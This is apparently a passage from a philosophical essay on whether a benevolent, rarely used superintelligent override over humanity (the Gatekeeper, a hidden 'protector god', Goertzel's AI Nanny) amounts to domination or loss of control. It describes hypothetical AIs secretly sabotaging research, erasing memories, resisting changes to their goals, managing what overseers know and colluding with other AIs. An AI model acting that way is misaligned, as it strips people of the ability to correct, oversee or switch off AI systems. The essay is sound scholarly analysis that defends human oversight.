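Suppose the moral training worked so well that nobody again formed an intention the machine would block. Harris's worry about moral mistakes would no longer apply, since the machine wouldn't be preventing any. The chaplain's worry about Alex wouldn't apply either. Sparrow's objection would be as strong as before, because it concerns what the machine could do to people. Harris's passport example would also still apply, but only to people who had a good reason to want the ability they had lost.

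Knowing about the machine would create a further difficulty. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, argues that people who knew about it couldn't justifiably praise themselves or others for not committing terrible acts. In our world, Young says, refraining from such acts deserves praise because we are aware that we could have done otherwise, whereas people who knew about the machine would be aware that they couldn't have.

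Frankfurt would answer that a woman who spares her business partner for moral reasons deserves credit whatever she believes about the machine. But she might not be able to tell whether those were her reasons. The machine leaves no trace, and a man whose mind it has changed feels the same revulsion at killing as a man who changed his own mind. So anyone who has been tempted to commit a grave wrong and then recoiled has some reason to wonder whether the machine intervened. Because people don't know how often it acts, they would have this doubt even if it had been idle for a century. The world assembly's delegates are better off in this respect, since they would notice if the AI annulled a vote.

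The case for the machine would also be weaker if it never had to intervene. Persson and Savulescu say that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself and that only preventing something worse can justify it. If they count only actual interference as bad, an idle machine does no harm, but it doesn't save any victims either. It would still protect people in case somebody relapsed, which could matter a great deal because a single person with a genetically engineered virus might kill millions. But people would have to weigh that protection against the risk that a self-teaching computer with access to every mind would one day change its own list of wrongs to block.

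## A friendly superintelligence that leaves people alone

The God Machine's purpose is to interfere, even if it seldom has to. A superintelligence, an AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task, might have no such purpose. Suppose it could rearrange human life at will but was benevolent and never overruled anyone. Republican theorists of freedom think people would still be unfree.

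### The kindly master

The word "domination" comes from *dominus*, the Latin word for a master of slaves. Philip Pettit, who revived the republican theory of freedom, holds that a slave with a kindly master is unfree, even if he never receives an order, because he needs the master's permission for everything he does. Pettit compares him to a horse whose rider has given it free rein. The horse chooses the path, but the rider can pull on the reins at any moment.

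Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes the three conditions for domination that Pettit gave in 1997. One party dominates another to the extent that all three are true:

1. It is able to interfere with the other.
2. Its power to interfere is arbitrary.
3. The interference would affect at least some of the choices open to the other.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) counts more than force as interference. It includes removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts.

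Pettit calls a power to interfere arbitrary if the person subject to it doesn't control its use, however wisely the holder would use it. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) gives an example. You want to drink less, so you hand a friend the key to your drinks cabinet and make him promise to return it only a day after you ask. When he makes you wait because of that promise, he interferes on your terms and doesn't dominate you. He does dominate you if he makes you wait because you have annoyed him, or because he has decided for himself that you drink too much. By the same reasoning, an AI would not dominate the world assembly's delegates if it annulled their votes only on instructions that they had given and could revoke.

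People can be dominated without knowing it. Pettit says that someone who learns only afterwards that another person had such power over him was unfree at the time. But whoever holds the power must know about it, since nobody can use a power at will without knowing they have it. The assembly's secret AI meets this condition. A superintelligence that had not yet noticed it could take over the world would not meet the condition, though it would probably notice soon.

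### How much does improbable interference matter?

The more familiar view today, which Isaiah Berlin defended, is that you are free to the extent that other people don't obstruct you. On this view, a slave whose master never interferes is free, which Pettit finds unacceptable.

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend a subtler version, which also counts interference that is likely to happen. According to Simpson, critics of this kind argue that a measure of *expected* non-interference over time captures everything valuable in republican freedom, including the assurance of being left alone. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but lives as a recluse. Kramer says the giant dominates his neighbours without making them less free. A friendly superintelligence that left people alone would be much like the giant.

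Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a superintelligence will turn against you this year, and that it would certainly succeed if it did. Suppose also that there is an even chance that a local gang will want to do you the same harm, but the police would stop all but one in 500 of its attempts. The risk is one in 1,000 in both cases, so Carter and Kramer have no reason to treat them differently. For Pettit, the cases are very different, because the police protect you even when the gang wants to hurt you, while only the AI's goodwill protects you from the AI.

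Republicans do take probability into account. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, say that protections should make interference as unlikely as possible *if* a powerful party wants to interfere. They deny that a low chance of the powerful party wanting to interfere makes someone free.

Pettit's main argument for this is that if freedom were just a low probability of interference, a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master. Pettit thinks the flattery only shows how unfree the slave is. A defender of the rival view could reply that a slave who has to flatter has lost the option of being rude, so a measure of interference already includes his loss. That is a good reply when the master is vain. But a superintelligence might leave people alone whether or not they were polite to it, and then, on the rival view, they would have lost almost no freedom.

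Even a small risk can become large over a long period. A risk of one in 1,000 each year comes to nearly 10% over a century, so Carter and Kramer's approach also gives people a reason to worry about a permanent superintelligence. Carter and Kramer differ from Pettit mainly about what would be reassuring. Strong evidence that the AI would stay friendly should satisfy them, whereas Pettit would want some way to stop it if it didn't.

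### Minsky's pets

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, intelligent machines might decide to keep them as pets. Robert Sparrow, who had used Pettit's theory against the God Machine, argued in 2023 that even this lucky outcome would be disastrous. Slightly condensed, Luck's reconstruction of the argument is:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should not want anything to dominate us.
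3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us, because it could interfere arbitrarily in our choices.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow's third step doesn't require the AI to ever interfere. He considers several ways its friendliness might still prevent it from dominating people.

A friendly superintelligence might interfere with people only when this was good for them. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. Pettit similarly argues that if I act paternalistically, following my own view of your interests and discounting your view of them, my will decides what happens to you. The AI's view of your interests might well be more accurate than yours, but that wouldn't give you any control over the AI.

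A friendly superintelligence might ask people what they want and then carry out their wishes, like a civil service with no policies of its own. Sparrow agrees that AI can be a useful tool for this. But he thinks a government's power is compatible with freedom only if citizens can check that power when the government's reasons fail to convince them, with overthrowing the government as their last resort. People who worry about superintelligence usually assume that it could defeat any attempt to overthrow it. If so, it would be consulting people only because it chose to.

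Engineers might also build the AI so that it never wanted to harm people. Sparrow distinguishes an AI that never *will* want to from one that never *can* want to. The first could still do whatever it liked if its wishes changed, so it would be like the kindly master. The second might leave people free, but Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, or that something with such limited desires would count as an agent. Making its motives unchangeable would also make any mistake in them permanent.

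According to Simpson, Pettit accepts an internal check on a powerful person if it is disabling, as a phobia is. A master whose phobia prevented him from giving an order would be different from one who thought the order wrong. An AI with a comparable incapacity might not dominate anyone, at least in the choices that the incapacity covered. But if the AI could remove the limit itself, the limit would be no more disabling than a promise, and if its engineers could remove it, people would be at the engineers' mercy.

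In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) offer a more precise way to decide which possible wishes count. Let *v* be how strongly a powerful party, A, wants to stop someone from doing something, and let *c* be how much A would lose by intervening. A will intervene if *v* is greater than *c*. They ask whether we can reasonably ignore every version of A that would intervene. For example, a friend who shares your house could hold you captive, but he would go to prison for a long time. Only a deranged version of him would accept that, and it is usually reasonable to ignore that possibility.

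A superintelligence that nobody could punish would have a *c* close to zero, so even a slight preference would make it intervene. The threat of prison restrains your friend even if he would quite like to keep you at home, but an AI's friendly values would restrain it only as long as it had them. Its designers therefore couldn't reassure a republican just by arguing that hostile versions of it are as far-fetched as the deranged housemate. They would have to show that nobody, including the AI, could change those values.

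### Looking it in the eye

People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they have enough protection to look each other in the eye without reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. They don't have to be equally rich or clever. Sparrow thinks people would fail the test with a superintelligence. It would probably have no eyes, and looking into its cameras would not reassure people that they were its equals.

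He also predicts that people would try to please it, as cats and dogs please their owners to get fed. People would have to plan their lives around how it might react, and even if they weren't afraid, they would know that they survived only because it let them.

This is an effect of anticipation, as when a delegate votes to keep the reserve wild for fear that the AI will publicly overrule her. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that targeted adverts won't spoil the surprise. He has changed his behaviour even though no advert has interfered with his plans. Sparrow's main argument doesn't depend on such effects, since it would apply equally to people who had never heard of the superintelligence.

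Trying to please something powerful doesn't always show that it dominates you. Lovett and Pettit point out that you may defer to someone because they have a vote on your pay rise. If people flattered a superintelligence to get their illnesses cured, they would be seeking a favour, and republicans would still need to know whether it could interfere with them before deciding whether it dominated them. Sparrow's comparison with pets blurs this distinction, since a dog that begs at the table may want food without fearing its owner.

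### What if it were God?

Luck grants that a friendly superintelligence might dominate people, but asks whether that would be so bad. He tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. This God need only be at least as powerful, knowledgeable and good as the AI, and might never intervene in the world.

Sparrow's reasons seem to apply to God too. God would be benevolent, but Sparrow's reasons also apply to a benevolent dictator. God might ask people's opinion before flooding the world, but they couldn't overthrow him if they disliked his decision, or look him in the eye as an equal. Sparrow doubts whether an AI with limited desires would be an agent, but this doesn't exempt God. A perfectly good God can't want anything immoral, and philosophers don't usually conclude that he isn't an agent. So if Sparrow is right, we should want God not to exist. Luck expects this to trouble anyone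 who wants God to exist, whether or not they believe he does.

His solution is to reject the first step of the argument. He compares two futures in which a superintelligence helps people transform themselves, and luxury slowly corrupts them. To protect their way of life, they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or is close to building one. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops the attack.

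Luck thinks the second future is clearly better, even though the AI in it dominates people. He concludes that we should want to be *optimally* free, meaning as free as possible while something could still interfere if interfering were right. An optimal dominator would also count the loss of freedom as a reason not to interfere. It would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

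Luck also uses parents as his everyday example of acceptable domination. The philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that removing all of parents' arbitrary power would deprive children of good care and intimacy, so we should aim for the least dominating way of raising children. Luck uses the example only to show that domination is sometimes permissible, not to claim that adults are like children compared with an AI.

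The comparison with God works well against the claim that no benefit could justify domination. But a republican could accept that an all-powerful God would make people unfree, and some might be relieved that there isn't one. The two cases also differ in an important way, because Luck's God is good by definition, whereas engineers would have to make an AI good and could be wrong about whether they had succeeded. Luck himself isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent. His argument therefore shows that an ideal dominator might be worth having, but it gives little guidance to people deciding whether to build a real one.

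The story about the aliens also doesn't support giving an AI all the power that Luck's has. The aliens have a strong claim to protection from humanity, but something that could only stop the attack would provide it. Luck's optimal dominator could also interfere in whom people married or what they taught their children, though it would refrain whenever interfering was wrong. Republicans object to this extra power, which doesn't benefit the aliens.

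### Three masters and a jogger

Simpson thinks Pettit's standard is so demanding that nobody could meet it, even in a world without AI. He imagines a slave with three masters. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave on his or her own, but any two could do it together. One is eager to interfere, but the other two are kind and refuse to help. The slave is clearly at the mercy of the kind ones, since either could change her mind and join in. If the eager master becomes kind too, two masters would have to change their minds instead of one, but the slave would still depend on their goodwill, which Pettit says isn't enough.

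If that is domination, Simpson argues, everyone is dominated, because there are always enough people nearby to overpower you if they worked together. Pettit can't easily deny that loose groups have this power, because he relies on citizens to keep their government in check, and they would have to act together to do it. Simpson thinks a group able to resist a state could also attack any one of its members.

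Simpson concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's self-restraint. This would also weaken Sparrow's argument. If your neighbours' decency can leave you free even though they could gang up on you, a superintelligence's decency might do the same.

Lovett and Pettit reply with the example of a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her, and some might want to, but they would have to know that they shared this wish, and they would need a plan. Most pairs of neighbours have neither, and asking around would be risky. Lovett and Pettit say that such neighbours could *become* able to attack her but aren't able to yet. They contrast them with the white customers of a café in the segregated American South, who all knew that if one of them told a black visitor to leave, the others would help to throw him out. Those customers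 dominated the visitor even if nobody spoke.

In 2026 Pettit made the same distinction between what is possible *for* an existing agent and the mere possibility *that* a dangerous agent might appear. He also answered the point about citizens resisting their government. Drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't enable them to attack cyclists together, because they have no shared plan to do that. Similarly, knowing how to vote out a government or protest against it doesn't give citizens a plan for persecuting a neighbour.

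This is convincing about the jogger but less so about the slave. Lovett and Pettit admit that three masters could easily make a plan, and that the slave may have good reason to fear them before they do. They attribute this fear to the probability that the masters will come to dominate him. His freedom then depends on whether the masters have already had a short conversation, which seems too small a difference to decide the matter.

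Whatever its weaknesses, the reply doesn't apply to a superintelligence. A single AI that could overpower humanity could make its own plan, without accomplices or a meeting place. Sparrow can therefore accept that your neighbours leave you free and still say that the superintelligence doesn't.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the real evil in the master's house is inferiority, which he calls subordination. In Pettit's account of his view, subordination exists only between individual human beings, and only if they notice the difference in power. A husband who never used or welcomed his legal power over his wife would not subordinate her. Pettit objects that Torvald's goodwill would then completely solve Nora's problem in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, even if the law still put her in his power. On Kolodny's view, an AI couldn't subordinate anyone, whether or not people knew about it. But he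 accepts that being subject to an alien power may be objectionable, and people would have that complaint against a superintelligence.

### Contesting a far more capable agent

A state is also much stronger than any of its citizens, and Pettit thinks people can live under one without domination only if they control it together, through a constitution, independent courts, elections and protest. Under his "tough-luck test", people who dislike a decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, should have good reason to think that they were merely unlucky and that the decision could have been made without official hostility. The farmer who wanted to settle in the reserve could think this about the assembly's vote, since he would have lost it without the AI. But the test is meant for a system of government that the people control, and nobody controls the AI in the assembly's world.

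Hamilton applies the same idea to the algorithms that select adverts and social media posts. People need what Pettit called "antipower", which is power over whoever has power over them. Hamilton thinks they lack it today, partly because technology companies operate across borders and change their products faster than governments can regulate them. Hamilton also discusses the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argue that algorithms could reduce domination. They say an algorithm can't be a master because it has no will of its own, and it can leave officials less room to act on whim. Even so, they think a bank's customers must be able to challenge an algorithm's decisions about loans. That remedy works because there are people at the bank to complain to. A superintelligence pursuing its own goals would have a will in any sense that matters here, and there might be nobody people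 could hold to account for what it did.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks whether people could control such an agent even under favourable conditions. Rost imagines a superintelligence with a limited official role, such as monitoring threats to human survival. It tries to do its job, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Human institutions have a constitutional right to suspend or dissolve it, but Rost argues that this right is not enough if people lack the practical ability to use it.

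He compares this AI with a central bank, which also knows more than the politicians who oversee it. The bank has to publish information, answer questions and accept that politicians can replace its leaders. If the bank is secretive, a committee can still question its governor, so one check can make up for the weakness of another. With a superintelligence, all three checks would tend to fail together. People might be unable to follow its reasoning, judge its answers or tell whether it deserved to be replaced, and it might be able to evade any penalty they chose.

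Better tools for reading an AI's internal workings might solve part of this. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. He thinks we should expect the second kind from a superintelligence, since its advantage comes from thinking in ways people can't. He concludes that political theorists have not yet explained what it would mean to contest the decisions of something so much more capable than people, because they have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds.

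One objection is that Rost gets this result because he judges the AI by standards designed for human governments. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results under the same standards. Central banks, for example, do fairly well on accountability, while a secret algorithm that American courts have used in sentencing does badly on legitimacy. The standards can therefore be used to distinguish between cases, but they may still be the wrong ones for a superintelligence.

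Rost's argument is stronger about judging a superintelligence than about stopping it, because people can switch off a machine they don't understand, provided the switch works. Rost says that using an override must not require abilities that the people in charge lack, but he adds that nobody has demonstrated an override that would work against an AI of this kind. Even a working switch would give people only crude control if they couldn't tell when to use it. Unlike the kindly master, the AI would still have a reason to keep them satisfied, but it might do so by managing what they knew.

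Rost suggests that any workable arrangement would probably need several AIs to check one another, which might stop any one of them from imposing its will. But if the AIs could communicate and agree on a plan, they would meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions for collectively dominating people, and far more easily than the jogger's neighbours. If they remained rivals, people would be safer but might have no control over the AIs that protected them. Lovett and Pettit note that republicans disagree about whether such protection would be enough. Some think a person is free if someone on their side keeps the powerful in check, while others require the person to exercise that control, at least indirectly.

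## The hidden guardian and the gatekeeper: what humanity would still decide

Rost suggested having several superintelligences check one another. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark considers the opposite arrangement, in which a single superintelligence prevents anyone from building a second. This scenario comes closest, of the twelve in his book, to a standby override over all of humanity.

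### The Gatekeeper

Tegmark calls this AI the Gatekeeper. Its only goal is to prevent another superintelligence while interfering as little as necessary. Its designers build this goal in so that it persists however much the AI improves itself. The Gatekeeper watches for rival projects with the least intrusive surveillance it can devise. If it finds one, it might first discourage the researchers, then distract them, and sabotage their work only if that fails. Tegmark suggests it could use nanotechnology to erase their memories of their progress.

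People would decide everything else. The Gatekeeper wouldn't stop a war, a famine or even human extinction, because its only goal is to prevent rivals. Tegmark imagines it watching over a society in which robots slightly less intelligent than people meet everyone's needs. But people would never get the technology that only a superintelligence could invent. If spreading life beyond the solar system requires such technology, they could never do it.

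People would probably know about the Gatekeeper, at least at first, because Tegmark expects the decision to build it to be controversial. But they might not know whether it had ever acted. A researcher whose memory it had erased would think she had made little progress, much as a man whose mind the God Machine has changed thinks he changed it himself. The Gatekeeper would also be very hard to remove, because another superintelligence is the thing most likely to overpower it.

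A Gatekeeper that never sabotaged anyone might still have influenced what people chose. Tegmark says it might begin by spreading ideas in praise of human self-determination and against superintelligence. If the ideas caught on, nobody would start a rival project and the Gatekeeper would have nothing to sabotage. It would still be part of the actual sequence behind their choice, because it would help explain why nobody wanted to start one. The Gatekeeper is an unused override only if people lose interest in superintelligence without its help.

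The people who chose to build a Gatekeeper would have an enormous influence on the future. They would bind themselves, like delegates who tell an AI to annul any vote they take in a panic. Their great-grandchildren would live under the same restriction without having agreed to it or being able to cancel it.

### The protector god

Tegmark's "protector god" tries to make people as happy as possible, but only in ways that let them feel in control of their own destiny. It hides so well that many people doubt it exists. If it had existed in the 1930s, Tegmark says, it might have worked out Hitler's plans and given him a fatal stroke. It might also prevent an accidental nuclear war in a way people would mistake for luck, or give someone the idea for a useful invention while they slept.

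Almost anything could trigger this AI to intervene, since it looks for any chance to make people happier without revealing itself. Sometimes it would let preventable suffering happen in order to stay hidden. Tegmark compares it to the codebreakers in the film *The Imitation Game*, who know about German submarine attacks in advance but intervene in only some of them to protect their secret.

The protector god intervenes too often to be a standby override, but it would leave most decisions alone. People couldn't tell which ones, because the AI deliberately preserves their feeling of control when it intervenes. If a country's leader died of a stroke, for example, its people couldn't tell whether the AI had caused it.

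People are unlikely to campaign against an AI they don't believe in. Tegmark adds that the AI might hold back human technology to keep its own far enough ahead to avoid detection. This would also make the AI harder to remove.

### The AI Nanny

Tegmark says the protector god is similar, apart from the hiding, to the "AI Nanny" that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). Goertzel feared that new technology would let small groups do more and more damage, and he thought nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would stay friendly. The Nanny would keep the world under control while people worked on that problem. It would be about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and it would have worldwide surveillance and a huge number of robots.

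The Nanny would also help to abolish disease and scarcity, so it would use much of its power every day. Only its mandate to prevent any technology that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals resembles a standby override. It would not need to use that power unless someone developed such a technology.

Goertzel includes some limits that Tegmark's scenarios lack. The Nanny has a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. If the Nanny were watching the world assembly and nine in ten people wanted the northern forest opened, it would be strongly inhibited from annulling a vote to open it, but this limit wouldn't protect the vote if just over half wanted that. The limit also depends on the Nanny's estimate of what people would think, since Goertzel doesn't require it to ask them.

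The Nanny must give up control of the world within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary. But it would hand control to a more intelligent AI rather than back to people, who would gain up to 200 years to work out what that AI should be like. A later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would hold off dramatically superhuman AI forever. That nanny would be much more like the Gatekeeper.

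People would know about the Nanny, but they might struggle to correct it before its term ended. It would resist changes to its goals, though it would have to stay open to the suggestion that it had misinterpreted them. Goertzel concedes that it might misinterpret the instruction to stay open, too. In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin objects that the Nanny would still be superintelligent and hard to control, and looks for a simpler kind of AI that could do the job.

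### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways in which powerful AI could disempower people:

- *Domination* is illegitimate power over people, meaning an ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. A basketball coach has power over the players, but doesn't dominate them if they consent to it and the coach uses it for their good.
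- *Incapacitation* is the loss of people's power to build a flourishing life, with food, shelter, friends and some meaning.
- *Disenfranchisement* is humanity's lack of influence over the shape of civilisation.

Like Pettit, Bales holds that domination can exist without being exercised. He agrees with Sparrow that AIs in charge of armies and economies would very probably dominate people in this sense, so he spends most of his paper on AIs that do use their power. He largely leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against people's interests. The protector god could do so if its aims changed, and unlike the coach, it never asked for anyone's consent.

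An unused override need not incapacitate anyone. Bales points out that an AI guarding against human threats might only have to keep people away from a few dangerous technologies, as governments already do. The Gatekeeper does roughly this, and nearly everyone could build as good a life under it as before. But a broader override could incapacitate people without ever being used. If an AI would stop anyone who tried to leave their home town, people who wanted to stay might live very well, but they would have lost the ability to make a life anywhere else.

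It is less clear whether an unused override can disenfranchise people. Suppose assemblies all over the world governed for a century under an AI that would have reversed any decision it disliked, as in the end state of Moon and Boudreaux's model, but it never disliked one. Did humanity influence the shape of civilisation during that century?

People had as much influence as ever, if "influence" means what they actually shape. They argued, voted and built things, and a historian could explain the whole century without mentioning the AI. But if it means what they *could* shape, they had only as much as the AI would have tolerated, which might have been very little.

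Bales's wording gives some support to each reading. He says that disenfranchisement would mean AI systems, rather than humans, playing the key role in how society develops, and an AI that does nothing doesn't play that role. But he also imagines people keeping Earth while AIs build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy, and he calls these people largely disenfranchised because they would be *unable* to shape the broadest sweep of civilisation. This example doesn't settle the question, since the AIs in it do shape civilisation.

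The ordinary meaning of the word favours the second reading. If officials strike a woman off the electoral roll, she has lost the franchise even if she never intended to vote. This reading needs a baseline, because many things, such as gravity, limit what people can shape without disenfranchising them. Bales supplies one when he writes of the influence humanity would otherwise have. By that baseline, an unused override disenfranchises people to the extent that they could have shaped civilisation in more ways without it.

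The first reading is still useful for deciding who deserves credit for what happened in that century, but people can't learn from it what would happen if they changed their minds.

Bales wouldn't call it disenfranchisement if AIs influenced civilisation by changing what people want and believe, though he thinks this kind of persuasion raises similar issues. The Gatekeeper's campaign against superintelligence would be an example of such persuasion, and removing the Gatekeeper wouldn't immediately undo the campaign's effects.

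The three kinds of disempowerment also don't specify how long the loss lasts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way ever to restore it. Under the Gatekeeper, people may never regain the choice to build a superintelligence, but they keep meaningful influence over most other things. The century example could meet both conditions if nobody could remove the AI.

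### An illustration with eight futures

How much an override takes away depends partly on how many futures it rules out. Suppose humanity faces three yes-or-no questions, and so can choose among eight futures. That choice amounts to log2(8) = 3 bits, one for each question.

If an AI would tolerate only three of the eight futures, people have log2(3) ≈ 1.6 bits of choice. If it would forbid only one future, they have log2(7) ≈ 2.8 bits. If it would tolerate only one future, they have log2(1) = 0 bits, even if that is the one they wanted.

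These figures are the same whether or not the AI ever acts. When people choose a future the AI tolerates, it stays idle, and they have lost nothing if influence means what they actually shape. If it means what they could shape, they have lost 1.4 bits under the AI that tolerates three futures and 0.2 bits under the AI that forbids one.

How lenient the Gatekeeper looks by this measure depends on how finely we divide up the futures. If another superintelligence, the one thing it forbids, counts as a single future, the loss is only 0.2 bits. But a world with another superintelligence could turn out in many ways. If we count eight of them and leave the other seven futures as they were, there are 15 futures, or about 3.9 bits. The Gatekeeper still leaves seven, or 2.8 bits, so the loss grows to 1.1 bits even though the Gatekeeper forbids the same thing as before. Its supporters and critics in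 Tegmark's book disagree in roughly this way. Supporters think it leaves humanity in charge, while critics think it cuts off most of what humanity might have become.

Counting bits also leaves out how much each future matters. If the seven permitted futures differed only in trivial ways, 2.8 bits of choice would matter very little. And if the one forbidden future were that in which people switched the AI off, they would have 2.8 bits today but could not stop the AI from forbidding six more futures tomorrow.

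### Has anyone lost control?

Writers on AI safety often discuss such scenarios as "loss of control", but they disagree about what the term means. According to a summary in *All Governances Papers*, a list of reports by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, some definitions focus on losing reliable direction or oversight of an AI, while others emphasise having no clear path to regaining control.

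*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI's behaviour. By this definition, developers could lose control of the assembly's AI before it had reversed any vote. But if an engineer had built the AI to enforce her own wishes and could steer it perfectly, there would be no loss of control, although the delegates would be just as unable to open the forest. The definition covers only developers' control of the AI, not whether anyone else controls their own future.

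The same paper borrows a distinction between passive and active loss of control from the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of AI experts. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. An unused override doesn't fit either description well, since the delegates make every decision themselves and the AI hasn't opposed them. It might count as active if the AI had evaded oversight to acquire its power.

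Chin and colleagues object that people who discuss loss of control often don't explain what control is. Their definition requires people to achieve their goals *reliably*, which means having enough capacity to deal with whatever might get in the way. Their example is keeping an office within two degrees of 20°C, which takes a heating or cooling system strong enough to counteract the weather. A weak boiler might manage this through a mild winter, but it isn't reliable because it would fail in a hard frost. Similarly, people who get everything they want under an idle AI may still lack control, because they would have failed if the AI had opposed them.

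Chin and colleagues add that one group can control a situation while another has lost control of it. Under the Gatekeeper, families, towns and governments could control most of what they control now, while a laboratory trying to build a superintelligence would have lost control of its main project. Humanity as a whole would still control its politics, but not whether another superintelligence is ever built.

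### An off switch that nobody uses

People who want to keep AI under human control already treat an unused power as valuable. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Anthropic's AI model Claude should not undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems. Anthropic wants this even if Claude turns out to have good values, in which case people might rarely need to stop it. If a model had good values but didn't accept such oversight, Anthropic says, people might well avoid a catastrophe, but only by luck. The world assembly was lucky about its forest in much the same way.

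This suggests an argument from parity. If people have some control over an AI because they could stop it, even though they never need to, then an AI that could stop people has some control over them too. So we shouldn't count an unused power when people hold it and ignore it when an AI does. The argument doesn't show that the AI's power is wrong, or that people control nothing.

One reply is that human oversight is legitimate and the AI's power isn't. Anthropic suggests judging power by whether it was gained through a fair process, is subject to checks such as courts and elections, and is used openly. These tests are mainly for people who might use AI to seize power, but they also apply to an AI's own power. The protector god fails all of them, at least if the public never agreed to it. A Gatekeeper that people had voted for might pass the test of fair process, but it would be subject to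 no checks afterwards and might sabotage research in secret. Anthropic also holds that human control of Claude can be illegitimate, as it would be if thieves stole the model or a group inside the company bypassed its official processes.

These are good reasons to prefer a human override to an AI one, but they don't show that the AI lacks control. A general who takes over a country in a coup controls it even though he has no right to. In Bales's terms, legitimacy determines whether power over people is domination, not whether someone has that power.

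Another reply is that people and AIs differ in how well they can judge each other. Anthropic defends human oversight by arguing that people can't yet verify whether an AI's values and judgment are good enough to trust, and it expects to give AIs more autonomy as trust grows. A superintelligence might be able to judge people much more accurately, in which case it couldn't defend its power over them in the same way. It might instead claim that the better judge should make the final decision. But people can't yet verify that it is the better judge, so they would have to trust its claim.

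The difference in ability also makes the two powers unequal. Anthropic wants Claude not to resist a shutdown by lying, sabotage or escape, which would matter less if people could always enforce one. With a sufficiently capable AI, the human off switch might work only because the AI let it. The assembly's AI doesn't need the delegates' cooperation. This inequality strengthens the argument from parity, because if a power that depends on the AI's cooperation counts as control, a power that works whether or not people cooperate should count too.
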